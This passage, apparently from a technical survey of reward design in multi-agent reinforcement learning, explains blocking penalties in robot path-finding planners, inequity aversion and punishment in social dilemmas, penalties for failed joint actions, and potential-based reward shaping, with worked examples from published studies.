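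An ablation experiment tested the penalty alongside PRIMAL's two other remedies for selfishness, demonstrations from a central planner and map sampling that favoured small, crowded maps. Removing any of the three made the agents settle on a worse policy, with longer episodes. The demonstrations already included agents making way for one another, so the agents evidently learned something from the penalty that they did not learn from imitation. Sartoretti and colleagues show the result only as training curves. They tested only one penalty size and one tolerance, so it is unclear whether a penalty of 1 or 5 would have worked as well.

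#### What the agent and the test can't see

The blocking test uses the whole map and every agent's position and goal, which a deployed robot would not have. This is acceptable because the reward is used only during training, and the robots then run the policy without the test.

A harder problem is that the agent may not see the agent it is blocking, which could be 40 cells away because the test ignores distance. Sartoretti and colleagues had rejected a shared critic for a similar reason. They argued that if an agent can't see that a long hallway is a dead end, a sudden fall in the critic's estimate will only confuse it. The same argument applies to their penalty. In response, they gave the network an extra output, trained to predict whether the agent is blocking anybody, as a kind of explanation for the penalty. This encourages the network to detect relevant features, such as a narrow passage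 with other agents' goals beyond it, but it can't reveal an agent outside the window. They did not test the extra output separately.

Removing agents one at a time also misses some blockages. If two robots are parked one behind the other in a corridor, removing either leaves the other in the way. The path gets no shorter, so neither robot receives a penalty, even though together they block the corridor. A designer could catch such cases by removing groups of parked robots, but this would require many more searches and deciding how to divide the penalty.

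The test can also penalise agents that have no choice, because it checks what would happen if the agent disappeared, which is not one of its available actions. A robot boxed in at the end of a passage may be unable to move and still count as blocking. The penalty can't change what the robot does at that point, but it gives the robot an incentive to avoid such passages in future.

### Charging for each blocked agent

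PRIMAL's successors ALPHA and SYLPH replaced the flat penalty with one that grows with the number of agents blocked. In ALPHA, an agent counts as blocking another if A* can find the other agent a path to its goal only with the blocker removed, or if the blocker lengthens that path by more than a tolerance the designer sets. The table compares the three designs.

| | PRIMAL | ALPHA | SYLPH |
|---|---|---|---|
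| Blocking penalty | 2 | 1 per agent blocked | 1 per agent blocked |
| Who pays it | An agent staying on its goal | An agent choosing to stand still | An agent occupying the space |
| Cost of stepping off, waiting once and returning | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Learns from a planner's demonstrations | In half of episodes | In some episodes | No |

A penalty that grows with the number of agents a robot blocks encourages partial improvements. A robot that can't avoid blocking someone still gains by moving from a spot where it blocks four others to one where it blocks only one, whereas a flat penalty would be the same in both spots.

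A blocking penalty that grows with the number of agents blocked can exceed the other penalties. The collision penalty is 2 in both ALPHA and SYLPH, so standing still becomes worse than colliding once an agent blocks three others. In ALPHA, where the blocking penalty applies to agents that choose to stand still, a trapped agent might do better to move into its neighbour, unless the penalty also applies to failed moves.

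SYLPH's results suggest that a blocking penalty alone does not solve the problem. The baseline in the ablation study was a version of PRIMAL with a newer learning algorithm and more information about the map. The SYLPH paper mentions no change to the blocking penalty, so the baseline presumably had one. Yet its agents blocked one another far more often than full SYLPH's did in mazes, in rooms (3.1 times per episode against 0.22) and on random maps (6.9 against 0.33). Neither ALPHA's ablation study nor SYLPH's removed the blocking penalty, so PRIMAL's remains the only direct test of it in this family of planners.

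SYLPH, published in 2024, sets the weight on imitation to zero but keeps the blocking penalty and the extra network output that predicts blocking. Its agents learned to make way without a planner's demonstrations to copy, although they also count part of their partners' rewards as their own, which gives them another incentive to make way.

### When one agent pays and everyone benefits

The blocking test would not detect an unhelpful agent in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. An agent that never cleans blocks no one, and the river would be just as dirty without it. The designer therefore has to decide how much cleaning each agent should do.

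Suppose a unit of cleaning reduces the cleaner's reward by k and produces apples worth b, which n agents share equally. The cleaner gets back b/n, so a selfish agent cleans only if the penalty h for not cleaning exceeds k − b/n. With k = 1, b = 3 and n = 10, the penalty must exceed 0.7. But if the penalty applies to every agent that isn't cleaning, all ten will go to the river and nobody will pick the apples. A workable penalty has to depend on how dirty the river is and how many agents are already cleaning it.

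In Harvest, helping means leaving enough apples for a patch to regrow. A designer could describe a penalty for taking the last apple as punishing harm or as punishing a failure to leave it for the others, but the agent receives the same penalty either way. This penalty is easier to apply than one for not cleaning because it follows from one agent's visible action.

The Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a simple example of this problem. In the two-player version, an agent that goes through the door receives a reward of 10, but the door opens only while the other agent holds a lever, which gives that agent a reward of −1. Going to the door while it is closed also gives −1. A selfish agent always does better by staying where it is than by pulling the lever, so neither agent escapes, although together they could have gained 9.

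Suppose an agent loses h if it leaves the lever alone while its partner waits at the door. If h is greater than 1, pulling the lever becomes the better choice, and there are two new equilibria in which one agent pulls and the other escapes. As with the doorway, the penalty does not determine which agent takes which role. Neither agent moving is also still an equilibrium, because the penalty applies only when a partner is waiting at the door.

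### Penalising agents for being ahead

Inequity aversion avoids having to define who should have helped. It penalises an agent for having more than the others, whatever the reason. The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments give up money for the sake of fairness:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1)·Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1)·Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

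where both sums run over all the other agents j. The term with α is a penalty for being behind, often described as envy, and the term with β is a penalty for being ahead, or guilt.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and finishes 5 ahead of it, so its reward falls to 5 − 5β. Cooperating gives it 3, which is more if β > 0.4. The sharing weight w has the same threshold because the two formulas are identical when w = β and the agent is ahead of one other agent.

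When its partner defects, an agent with enough reward sharing still cooperates, but an inequity-averse agent does not. Under inequity aversion, a lone cooperator gets 0 − 5α, which is less than the 1 it would get by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria when β is above 0.4. Inequity aversion protects agents from exploitation, but it gives them no incentive to start cooperating when both are defecting.

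The value of β should stay below 1, because above that an agent that is ahead of every other agent would gain by throwing away some of its own reward, even though this helps no one.

Hughes and colleagues extended inequity aversion to Markov games in 2018. Agents in these games receive rewards at different times, so comparing rewards at each step would briefly make an agent that had just picked an apple look better off. The researchers instead compared running totals that give less weight to older rewards. In Cleanup, the guilt term increased cooperation by giving agents a reason to clean. In Harvest, the envy term was more effective, and it worked even when only one agent in five had it, because agents that had fallen behind punished those that picked too many apples.

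### Punishment by other agents

When the designer's program applies a penalty, no agent has to give up reward to enforce it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same is true of inequity aversion, which reduces only the penalised agent's reward. Agents that have to punish one another face an additional problem, because each would rather leave the punishing to another agent.

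Dong and colleagues analyze this in a game for ten agents. An agent can contribute 1 to add 3 to a common pot, defect by taking a share of the pot without contributing, or stay out and receive 1. If all ten contribute, each gains 2, but any one could gain 0.7 more by defecting. Punishers contribute and also give up 0.35 to take 2 from each defector, so a single punisher is enough to make defecting unprofitable.

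However, if three agents defect, a punisher earns 1.05 less than an ordinary contributor, who benefits from the punishment just as much. For agents that learn by following the gradient of their expected reward, the pull towards punishing minus the pull towards merely contributing is

−k·Σ θⱼᴰ, summed over all j ≠ i

where k is the cost of punishing one defector and θⱼᴰ is the probability that agent j defects. This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so punishers turn into ordinary contributors. Defectors then return, and most agents eventually stay out of the game. Dong and colleagues found no starting mix of strategies that led to lasting cooperation.

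Letting punishers also punish contributors who don't punish created a range of starting points from which cooperation lasted, and one of three simulated populations reached that range. A rule that nudges agents that treat the pot the same way to punish alike created a larger range. With probability 0.2, the rule converts the minority among contributors and punishers to the majority's choice. But the designer has to impose this conformity, which gives up some of the independence that punishment between agents was meant to allow.

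#### Learning whom to punish

Learning agents also have to discover that punishment is worthwhile and whom to punish. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups of five agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could punish after every round. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. The punisher got some of the 10 back only if the target had defected.

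When the refund was 7, punishing a defector left an agent with a net loss of 3, and no group learned to punish or cooperate. Punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, and some agents could choose partners by reputation, but this was not enough of an incentive. When the refund was 12, punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2. Agents then punished defectors, and every group learned to cooperate.

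Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, with third-party punishment by agents that took no part in the round. Groups using direct punishment often punished cooperators at first. They began to punish defectors more accurately after about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly after about 350. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation in the end, but agents using it never completely stopped punishing cooperators.

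Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and soonest but always had the lowest total reward, so a designer who measured only the cooperation rate would have picked the worst arrangement for the agents' rewards. Each encounter gave these groups twice as many chances to punish, and every punishment of a cooperator reduced the two agents' combined reward by 13. Groups using direct punishment cooperated slightly less but had the highest total reward because they eventually punished least.

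The simulation always labelled cooperators and defectors correctly, so these mistakes came only from the agents' learning. Agents would probably make more mistakes in a task where they had to judge whether somebody could have helped.

### What punishment costs the group

A central institution can take over punishment from the players, but it must spend resources to do so. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on total welfare, which they define as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. The players copy others, and are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. They do not use reinforcement learning.

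In one of the games, a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. The institution spends θ on each player it targets, either raising a cooperator's payoff by aθ or lowering a defector's by âθ, where a and â are the efficiencies of reward and punishment. With i cooperators among N players, total welfare is as follows.

| Policy | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Reward cooperators | i(b − c) + i(a − 1)θ |
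| Punish defectors | i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + â)θ |

When a = 1, a reward is a transfer from the institution to the player and leaves total welfare unchanged. A punishment reduces total welfare by both the institution's spending and the defector's loss. Suppose there are 100 players, half of them cooperating, with b = 2, c = 1, θ = 1 and both efficiencies at 1. Total welfare is 50 with rewards and −50 with punishments.

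The gap narrows as cooperation spreads, because there are fewer defectors to punish. If everyone cooperates, punishment doesn't reduce the group's welfare, whereas an inefficient reward reduces it by (1 − a)θ for every cooperator. At a = 0.8 and with all 100 players cooperating, welfare would be 80 under rewards and 100 under punishments.

Nguyen and colleagues average welfare over the course of the population's evolution and derive the efficiency at which reward is better. If the two policies are equally efficient, reward gives at least as much welfare at every level of spending per player when

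a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H)

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 players, this is only about 0.09, so a reward that delivers a tenth of what the institution spends still does better than an equally inefficient punishment. The best level of punishment was often zero. To find a case where punishing raised welfare, they had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost.

The average covers only the period when the population contains both cooperators and defectors. It leaves out the time after everyone has begun to cooperate, when the threat of punishment can be maintained without punishing anyone. This favours reward over punishment, particularly if cooperation would last a long time once established.

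The result also has limited relevance to penalties that exist only during training. When PRIMAL's trainer subtracts 2 from a simulated robot's reward, nobody loses anything of value, and the finished system may not include the penalty. A penalty causes a real loss if it is a fine or lost time, or if agents continue to punish one another after training.

### Rewarding help

A penalty for failing to help gives agents a reason to avoid situations where they might have to help. Suppose a robot that passes a busy loading bay has a one-in-five chance of having to help there. Helping reduces its reward by 2 because of lost time, and refusing incurs a penalty of 3. Even if the robot always helps, it loses 0.4 on average per pass, so it does better to take any detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.4. Raising the penalty will not stop the detours, because a robot that avoids the bay never incurs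 it. The net-carrying pursuers avoided the arena's walls for a similar reason.

A bonus larger than the cost of helping reverses this incentive. If the robot gains 3 for helping at a cost of 2, it benefits from passing the loading bay. In the Escape Room, the agent at the door could give the bonus to the agent at the lever, and any amount between 1 and 10 would leave both better off than if neither had moved.

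Agents can create problems to collect a bonus for solving them. If PRIMAL had given a robot a reward of 2 each time it stopped blocking another, the robot could have stepped off its goal, waited and returned for a net reward of 0.9, then repeated this while the other robot was still stuck. A penalty for blocking can't be exploited this way, so it is a safer way to discourage obstruction. A bonus is better suited to tasks such as cleaning a river, where agents can easily stay away and work done is easier to measure than work neglected.

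Agents can also learn to reward one another. Yang and colleagues showed that this can lead to cooperation, but according to Dong and colleagues, the method is limited to groups of two or three, and cooperation repeatedly rises and collapses during training. Rewarding others has the same problem as punishing them, since each agent benefits when another gives up some of its own reward to encourage help. Dong and colleagues' system lets each agent reward or punish every other agent, but doing either reduces its own reward. The part of the agent that makes these decisions learns only from the environment's rewards and what the agent gives up, not from what it receives from others. Dong and colleagues warn that without this restriction, agents could learn to pass rewards back and forth regardless of what anyone was doing.

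## Penalties for failed joint attempts

The failed-attempt penalty (f) is meant to teach agents not to start a task that needs two agents, such as lifting a long table, until a partner is ready. But untrained partners act more or less at random, so most early attempts fail, and an agent may learn never to attempt such tasks.

### The climbing game and the penalty game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied the problem in small, fully cooperative games for two agents. In the climbing game, each agent picks one of three actions without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoff both agents receive for each pair of actions, and each action's average payoff against a partner that picks at random.

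| | Column agent: X | Column agent: Y | Column agent: Z | Row agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Row agent: Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Row agent: Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Column agent's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose X. But X averages −6.3 against a partner that chooses at random, because a third of the time the partner picks Y and both agents lose 30. Z has the best average for both agents, so they tend to start there and receive 5. The row agent can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to Y, and the column agent can raise it to 7 by following. They stop there because an agent that tries X while its partner plays Y loses 30.

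This is an example of relative overgeneralization, in which agents learn to avoid the best joint action because it yields low rewards while their partners still act at random. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to research on evolving teams of programs.

In the penalty game, the designer can vary the size of the loss.

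| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 0 | −f |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | −f | 0 | 10 |

X and Z are equally good plans, but the agents incur the penalty f if one follows X and the other follows Z. With a partner that chooses at random, X and Z each average (10 − f)/3 and Y averages 2/3, so Y has the highest average reward once f exceeds 8. With a penalty of 100, Claus and Boutilier found it virtually certain that the agents would settle on Y and receive 2 instead of 10. The agents were more likely to coordinate on X or Z when the penalty was closer to zero.

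The agents in that test kept a separate estimate for every pair of actions, so they could learn that X gave a reward of 10 when both chose it. This made little difference, because they chose actions by averaging those estimates over the partner's past actions. A learner therefore needs to know the joint rewards accurately and also either try the good combination often enough or choose actions in a way that gives it more weight. Both games are still used as tests, for example in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

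### The break-even penalty

Suppose two hunters stand beside their prey. Catching it together earns R, and a hunter that tries alone loses f. If the partner joins in with probability q, trying is better than doing nothing when

qR − (1 − q)f > 0, or q > f/(R + f)

With R = 10 and a partner that picks one of six actions at random, q is 1/6 and the break-even penalty is 2. With a larger penalty, a hunter loses more on average from failed attempts than it gains from catches.

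The calculation changes if the whole team pays the penalty. A hunter that stays out while its partner tries alone then loses f as well, which gives it another reason to join in. The condition becomes q > f/(R + 2f), and the break-even penalty rises to 2.5. (A failed-attempt penalty on one agent combined with an equal failure-to-help penalty on the other gives the same condition.)

| Penalty f, for R = 10 | Partner must join more often than, if the hunter alone pays | If the team pays |
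|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 4 | 29% | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 40 | 80% | 44% |

The last column never reaches 50%, so no team penalty makes trying worse than staying out if partners join in at least half the time.

A joint attempt is harder to justify when a hunter has a safe alternative. If the alternative gives a reward of s, and only the hunter receives the penalty, the attempt is worthwhile only when q exceeds (f + s)/(R + f). *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which a joint catch gives 5, the safe choice gives 2 and hunting the stag alone gives −5. A hunter should then go for the stag only if its partner will join with a probability above 0.70.

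The break-even penalty also falls quickly when the task needs more partners. If each partner joins with probability 1/6, two partners both join with probability 1/36. For a reward of 10, the break-even penalty is 2 with one partner, about 0.29 with two, and about 0.05 with three. A penalty that is harmless in a task for two agents may stop a team of four from ever attempting the task.

#### Why the problem reinforces itself

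Agents soon stop acting at random. Many learners take the action they currently rate highest on most steps and explore by picking a random action on the rest. If both hunters explore on 5% of steps and have come to rate catching below their other actions, each tries it only once in 120 steps on average, and the break-even penalty falls from 2 to about 0.08. A penalty of 1, which would not have discouraged catching when the agents acted at random, is now more than ten times the break-even value.

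The same calculation favours trying much more once the hunters have learned to catch, because each then tries on about 96% of steps. The break-even penalty is then 230. Both hunters trying and both holding back are equilibria at any penalty above zero, since each hunter does best to match its partner. The penalty mostly affects which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Eight hunters on a grid

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, tested a range of penalties on a larger version of the hunt. Eight hunters chase eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each hunter sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The team earns 10 when two hunters next to a prey try to catch it at the same time, and receives the penalty when a hunter tries alone and fails. After a catch, the two hunters and their prey leave the grid, so the team can make at most four catches and earn at most 40.

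As in the calculation above, the hunters have six actions: they can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch. But the break-even figure of 2 assumes that exactly one partner is already beside the prey and that nobody moves. On the real grid a partner may be out of reach, which makes a lone attempt more likely to fail. A joint catch also becomes more likely in one respect, because a hunter beside its prey cannot move onto the prey's cell. It therefore has at most five actions and, when acting at random, tries to catch at least a fifth of the time. With a team penalty, that alone would raise the break-even figure from 2.5 to 3.3. The calculation explains why a threshold exists but not exactly where it falls.

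Without a penalty, VDN, a standard method, did as well as Böhmer and colleagues' method. As the penalty grew, VDN became less reliable, and at 1.5 it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, hunters trained with VDN and two other standard methods, QMIX and independent Q-learning, stopped trying to catch anything and ended with a return of 0.

#### Why separate values cannot describe the hunt

When the team penalty is 2, whether a hunter should try to catch the prey depends on what its partner is doing. If the partner is also trying to catch it, joining in raises the team's reward by 12, from −2 to 10. If the partner is doing something else, the same action lowers the reward by 2, from 0 to −2.

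An independent learner keeps one estimate for catching, so it averages over the cases where its partner catches and where its partner waits. VDN estimates the team's return by adding up one value per agent, so catching contributes the same amount whatever the partner does. QMIX can combine the values in more complicated ways, but the team's estimate can never fall when one agent's value rises. It therefore cannot rank catching above waiting when the partner catches and below waiting when the partner waits.

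With a partner that catches a sixth of the time, the average effect of catching is +0.33 at a penalty of 2 and −1 at a penalty of 4. All three methods could represent the policy in which everyone catches, but they can't learn it if the average is negative, because the estimates they learn from make catching look worse than not catching.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small game in which two agents receive 8 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX estimated that the best joint action was worth −7.76 instead of 8. Its estimates for the combinations worth 0 were almost exactly right, so it chose one of those.

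Böhmer and colleagues' method adds an estimate for every pair of agents, based on both agents' actions. The agents choose a joint action by passing messages about these estimates to one another. At a penalty of 2, the agents learned to hunt almost perfectly in every training run with all 28 pairs linked. When the agents were linked only in a ring, a line or a star, some runs succeeded and others scored 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early lucky catches happened between agents with no link, so no pair estimate recorded the reward.

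The drawback is that the agents must communicate before every action or have a central controller. QTRAN, an older method that estimates the value of all eight agents' actions together, also learned the task but needed far more experience, because eight agents with six actions each have more than 1.6 million joint actions.

### Learning despite the penalty

Later methods mostly try to make successful joint attempts more frequent during training, or to give them more weight when they occur.

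#### Practising with smaller penalties

*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trains agents on several versions of a task at once, each with slightly different rewards. In some versions the penalty is small enough for the agents to learn to catch prey. The agents sometimes follow the policies they learned on these easier versions, which makes catches more common and so helps them learn the versions with larger penalties. Over training, they choose actions based on the real task's reward more and more often, and eventually they always do.

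Their hunt had eight predators and three prey, and each catch took three predators at once. A catch earned 1, and an attempt by only one or two predators incurred a penalty, which was set at four sizes from 0.004 to 0.016. VDN learned the task at 0.004 but failed at 0.008 and above. This matches the direction of the earlier calculation, since a catch that needs two partners tolerates much smaller penalties. UneVEn learned the task at all four penalty sizes, over six training runs each. However, it requires the designer to specify which events the reward counts and how much each is worth, so that the program can vary those amounts.

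#### Assuming that partners will do their part

An agent can also learn optimistically, by assuming that its partner caused a bad result and will improve. The simplest version ignores every result worse than expected. Hysteretic learning instead adjusts its estimates less after bad results than after good ones. Lenient learning ignores many bad results, though typically fewer as training goes on. Claus and Boutilier had already proposed optimistic exploration in 1998.

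Zhu and colleagues developed a version called MMQ for agents that learn separately and never see one another's data. Each agent learns to predict the range of states that could follow its action, depending on what the others do. It samples states from that range and updates its estimate using the best of them. In one test, two agents had to enter a circle around a target together, and entering alone brought a penalty. The table gives average returns over eight training runs. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

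| Method | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMQ | −15.7 | −18.0 |
| Hysteretic learning | −19.1 | −50.1 |
| Ordinary independent learning | −30.9 | −60.3 |

Hysteretic learning did nearly as well as MMQ at the smaller penalty but mostly failed at the larger one. The ordinary learners all scored close to −60 at the larger penalty and never learned to enter together.

If a joint attempt sometimes fails by chance, an optimistic agent may attribute the failure to its partner and keep overrating the attempt. Zhu and colleagues developed their theory for environments without randomness, but MMQ also outperformed the other methods in a test with some randomness.

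#### Exploring the promising actions

Zhang and colleagues used optimism only for exploration. Each agent chooses actions using a network trained on ordinary returns, except when it explores. It then favours actions with high estimates from a second network, which estimates the highest return each action could bring and barely lowers its estimates after a bad result.

Their settings suggest why this works. If one of six actions has the highest optimistic rating and the rest have the lowest, the agent picks it on about 60% of exploratory steps, rather than 17%. This preference reaches full strength after 20,000 steps, when the agent still explores on about 90% of steps. A hunter could then be trying to catch on as many as 54% of steps, which is above the 50% at which a team penalty of any size stops deterring attempts.

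Tests of optimistic exploration used a hunt with a reward of 10 and penalties of 2 and 4, with five training runs for each setting. Without it, QMIX ended at 0 at both penalties, while VDN learned to hunt at a penalty of 2 but failed at 4. The break-even figure of 2.5 happens to fall between those two penalties. With optimistic exploration, both methods learned the task at both penalties, and did so faster than QTRAN and two versions of QMIX that give good joint actions extra weight.

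VDN's success at a penalty of 2 conflicts with Böhmer and colleagues' result. The tasks are similar but not identical, and Zhang and colleagues lengthened the period of random exploration, which may have exposed VDN to more successful catches. The same penalty may therefore prevent learning in one training set-up but not in another.

More ordinary exploration does not solve the problem. At a penalty of 4, Zhang and colleagues also tried QMIX with uniformly random exploration, with noise added to its estimates, and with a curiosity bonus for situations it predicted poorly. In all three cases, the hunters ended up doing nothing.

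#### Results from 2026

In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that methods that can represent joint payoffs may still settle on a poor choice. They examine which joint actions a learner keeps choosing once it has started to choose them. One recent method can get stuck on any of several poor joint actions, and another can find the best joint action but then stop choosing it.

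Their solution trains in rounds. After each round, the learner counts a reward only by how much it exceeds the reward for the joint action already found, and counts anything lower as zero. In the climbing game, suppose the agents have settled on Z, which gives a reward of 5. In the next round, a reward of 11 counts as 6, 7 as 2 and 6 as 1, while the losses of 30 count as 0. With a partner who chooses at random, X now averages 2 for both agents, more than either of the other actions, so both would switch to X and receive 11. The method also outperformed existing ones in experiments on the predator-prey hunt.

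The problem also occurs outside hunts. In a task from *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), only the few agents with the strongest signals should act. Adding a penalty for coordination failures among agents with similar signals substantially reduced the success of all the comparison methods. A policy that accounted for how the agents' actions depend on one another coped with the penalty, but without those connections it failed like the others.

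### Keeping, dropping or delaying the penalty

A designer who can choose the penalty has simpler options than a new learning method, and the choice depends first on whether a failed attempt does real harm. If a robot will break something by lifting its end of a table alone, the trained robot has to know when to wait, and it can learn this only if lone attempts reduce its reward. Without a penalty, a hunter beside its prey has no reason to learn to check whether anyone is there to help, because trying to catch the prey is always one of its best actions.

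To see what happens when the training penalty is too small, Gupta and colleagues trained agents with a penalty of 0.004 and tested them with penalties of 0.2 and 0.5. The policies from VDN and two other methods worked at the training penalty but did badly at the higher ones because they had not learned to avoid failed attempts. UneVEn's agents, which had practised with a range of rewards, handled both higher penalties.

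Dropping a realistic penalty can also make a learning method look better than it is. The default reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of simulated battles, does not penalize the team for losing its own units. Gupta and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers left this penalty out deliberately, with QMIX in mind. When Gupta and colleagues counted the team's own losses as heavily as the enemy's, QMIX and VDN failed on many maps, including one that the benchmark classes as easy. With half that weight, both methods still did well. A commander who cares about casualties would want the full weight, so results with the easier reward don't show how well a method would meet that commander's goal.

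If a failed attempt wastes only time, the designer can usually leave out the penalty. The step cost already discourages wasted time, and it does not discourage attempts in particular because it is the same for a hunter that tries and one that stands still.

A penalty is also less dangerous when attempts fail because too many agents take part. In *Coordination Matters* (2026), five agents choose among 12 tasks and sometimes pick the same one. The experimenters subtracted 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost such a conflict. Conflicts fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for three learning methods, while the task return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4%. An agent can avoid this penalty by picking another task, but a hunter can't completely avoid the penalty for lone attempts without giving up the hunt.

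Some penalties for poor coordination help agents work with unfamiliar partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) varied a training penalty attached to selected states in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one set of tests, agents trained without the penalty coordinated worst with new partners on all three kitchen layouts. Moderate penalties improved scores, but very large ones lowered them again.

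#### Raising the penalty as agents improve

When the harm is real, the designer can still delay the penalty or start with a small one. For a penalty that falls on the agent that tries, the break-even formula gives a ceiling at each stage:

f < Rq/(1 − q)

With a reward of 10, the ceiling on the penalty is 2 when partners join a sixth of the time, 10 when they join half the time and 40 when they join 80% of the time. The designer could measure how often a nearby partner joins and raise the penalty gradually to its real value, keeping it well below the ceiling along the way. If partners join less often after an increase, the penalty should come down quickly, because each hunter that gives up makes the others' attempts less likely to succeed. The racing drones learned in a similar order, flying the course before they could collide with opponents.

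Of these experiments, UneVEn comes closest to testing this idea, although it mixes small and large penalties instead of raising one penalty on a schedule. A schedule leaves agents less time to train at the final penalty, and they need that time to learn when not to attempt the joint action.

Raising the reward for success has the same effect on the break-even point as lowering the penalty, but it also makes collisions and delays matter less by comparison. Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged can lead agents towards their first joint success without that side effect.

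The designer can also change what the agents observe. A hunter that has only the average rate at which partners join, one time in six, can't tell which attempts are likely to succeed. If it can observe whether its partner is in position and about to act, it can wait until success is likely, and even a large penalty then reduces its return very little. For two robots at a table, a "ready" signal may be easier to add than a carefully tuned penalty, though the robots still have to learn to use it.

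## Shaping rewards and contribution rewards

Agents that rarely succeed learn little from the task reward. A designer can add a shaping reward, extra reward for signs of progress, such as a predator moving closer to its prey. But the agents may learn to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. If a robot gains 1 for every step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn a high total reward by stepping back and forth for the whole episode.

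Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of shaping reward that prevents this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher for more promising states. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains when it steps towards its goal and loses the gain again when it steps back.

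### Why potentials leave the goal intact

Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. After T steps, the total is γᵀ times the potential of the final state, minus Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

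Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer must know more about the environment to rule this out. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

With potential-based shaping, the final state must have zero potential. If the goal has a potential of 10 and the episode ends there, an agent that reaches it keeps up to 10 in extra reward, which an agent that runs out of time elsewhere does not get. Mannion, Duggan and Howley avoid this in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* by adding one last step to a state with zero potential. This step removes the agent's accumulated potential from its total reward.

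Leaving out γ also changes the objective slightly. Many designers reward the reduction in distance, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to minus the distance. Compared with the correct form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), this adds a penalty of (1 − γ) times the distance at every step. With γ at 0.99, a robot 20 cells from its goal loses an extra 0.2 per step, two-thirds of the 0.3 step cost in ALPHA and SYLPH.

### Potentials with several agents

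Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to Markov games. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping lowers all of an agent's returns by the same amount, so its best response does not change. Because this holds for every agent, the game keeps the same equilibria, even if the designer shapes only some of the agents or gives each a different potential.

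But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates for each state s. Shaping therefore changes what an agent tries first. A single agent that explores enough will still find the best policy, but when there are several agents, each one's early choices affect what the others learn, so the group may reach a different equilibrium.

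*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) demonstrated this with a small game. One agent first chooses between a safe branch, worth 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions and receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. With a partner that picks at random, the risky branch averages 0, so the safe branch looks better at first. Without shaping, pairs of Q-learners learned to take the risky branch and match in fewer than 10% of cases. Each test covered 100 runs of 500 episodes.

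Pairs were much more likely to learn the matching outcome when the potential rose towards it, and every pair played safe when the potential rose towards the safe outcome. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game.

Devlin also gave the mismatched outcome the highest potential, 15, against 10 for the state before it. No pair learned to mismatch. Entering the mismatched state brought a shaping reward of 0.99 × 15 − 10 = 4.85, but because the potential was zero at the end of the episode, the next step subtracted 15 on top of the game's own loss of 10. Surprisingly, these pairs learned to match more often than the pairs encouraged to match. Devlin attributes this to the potential of the risky branch, which made the agents try it more. That explains why they did better than unshaped pairs, but not why they did better than the pairs encouraged to match, since both designs gave the risky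 branch the same potential.

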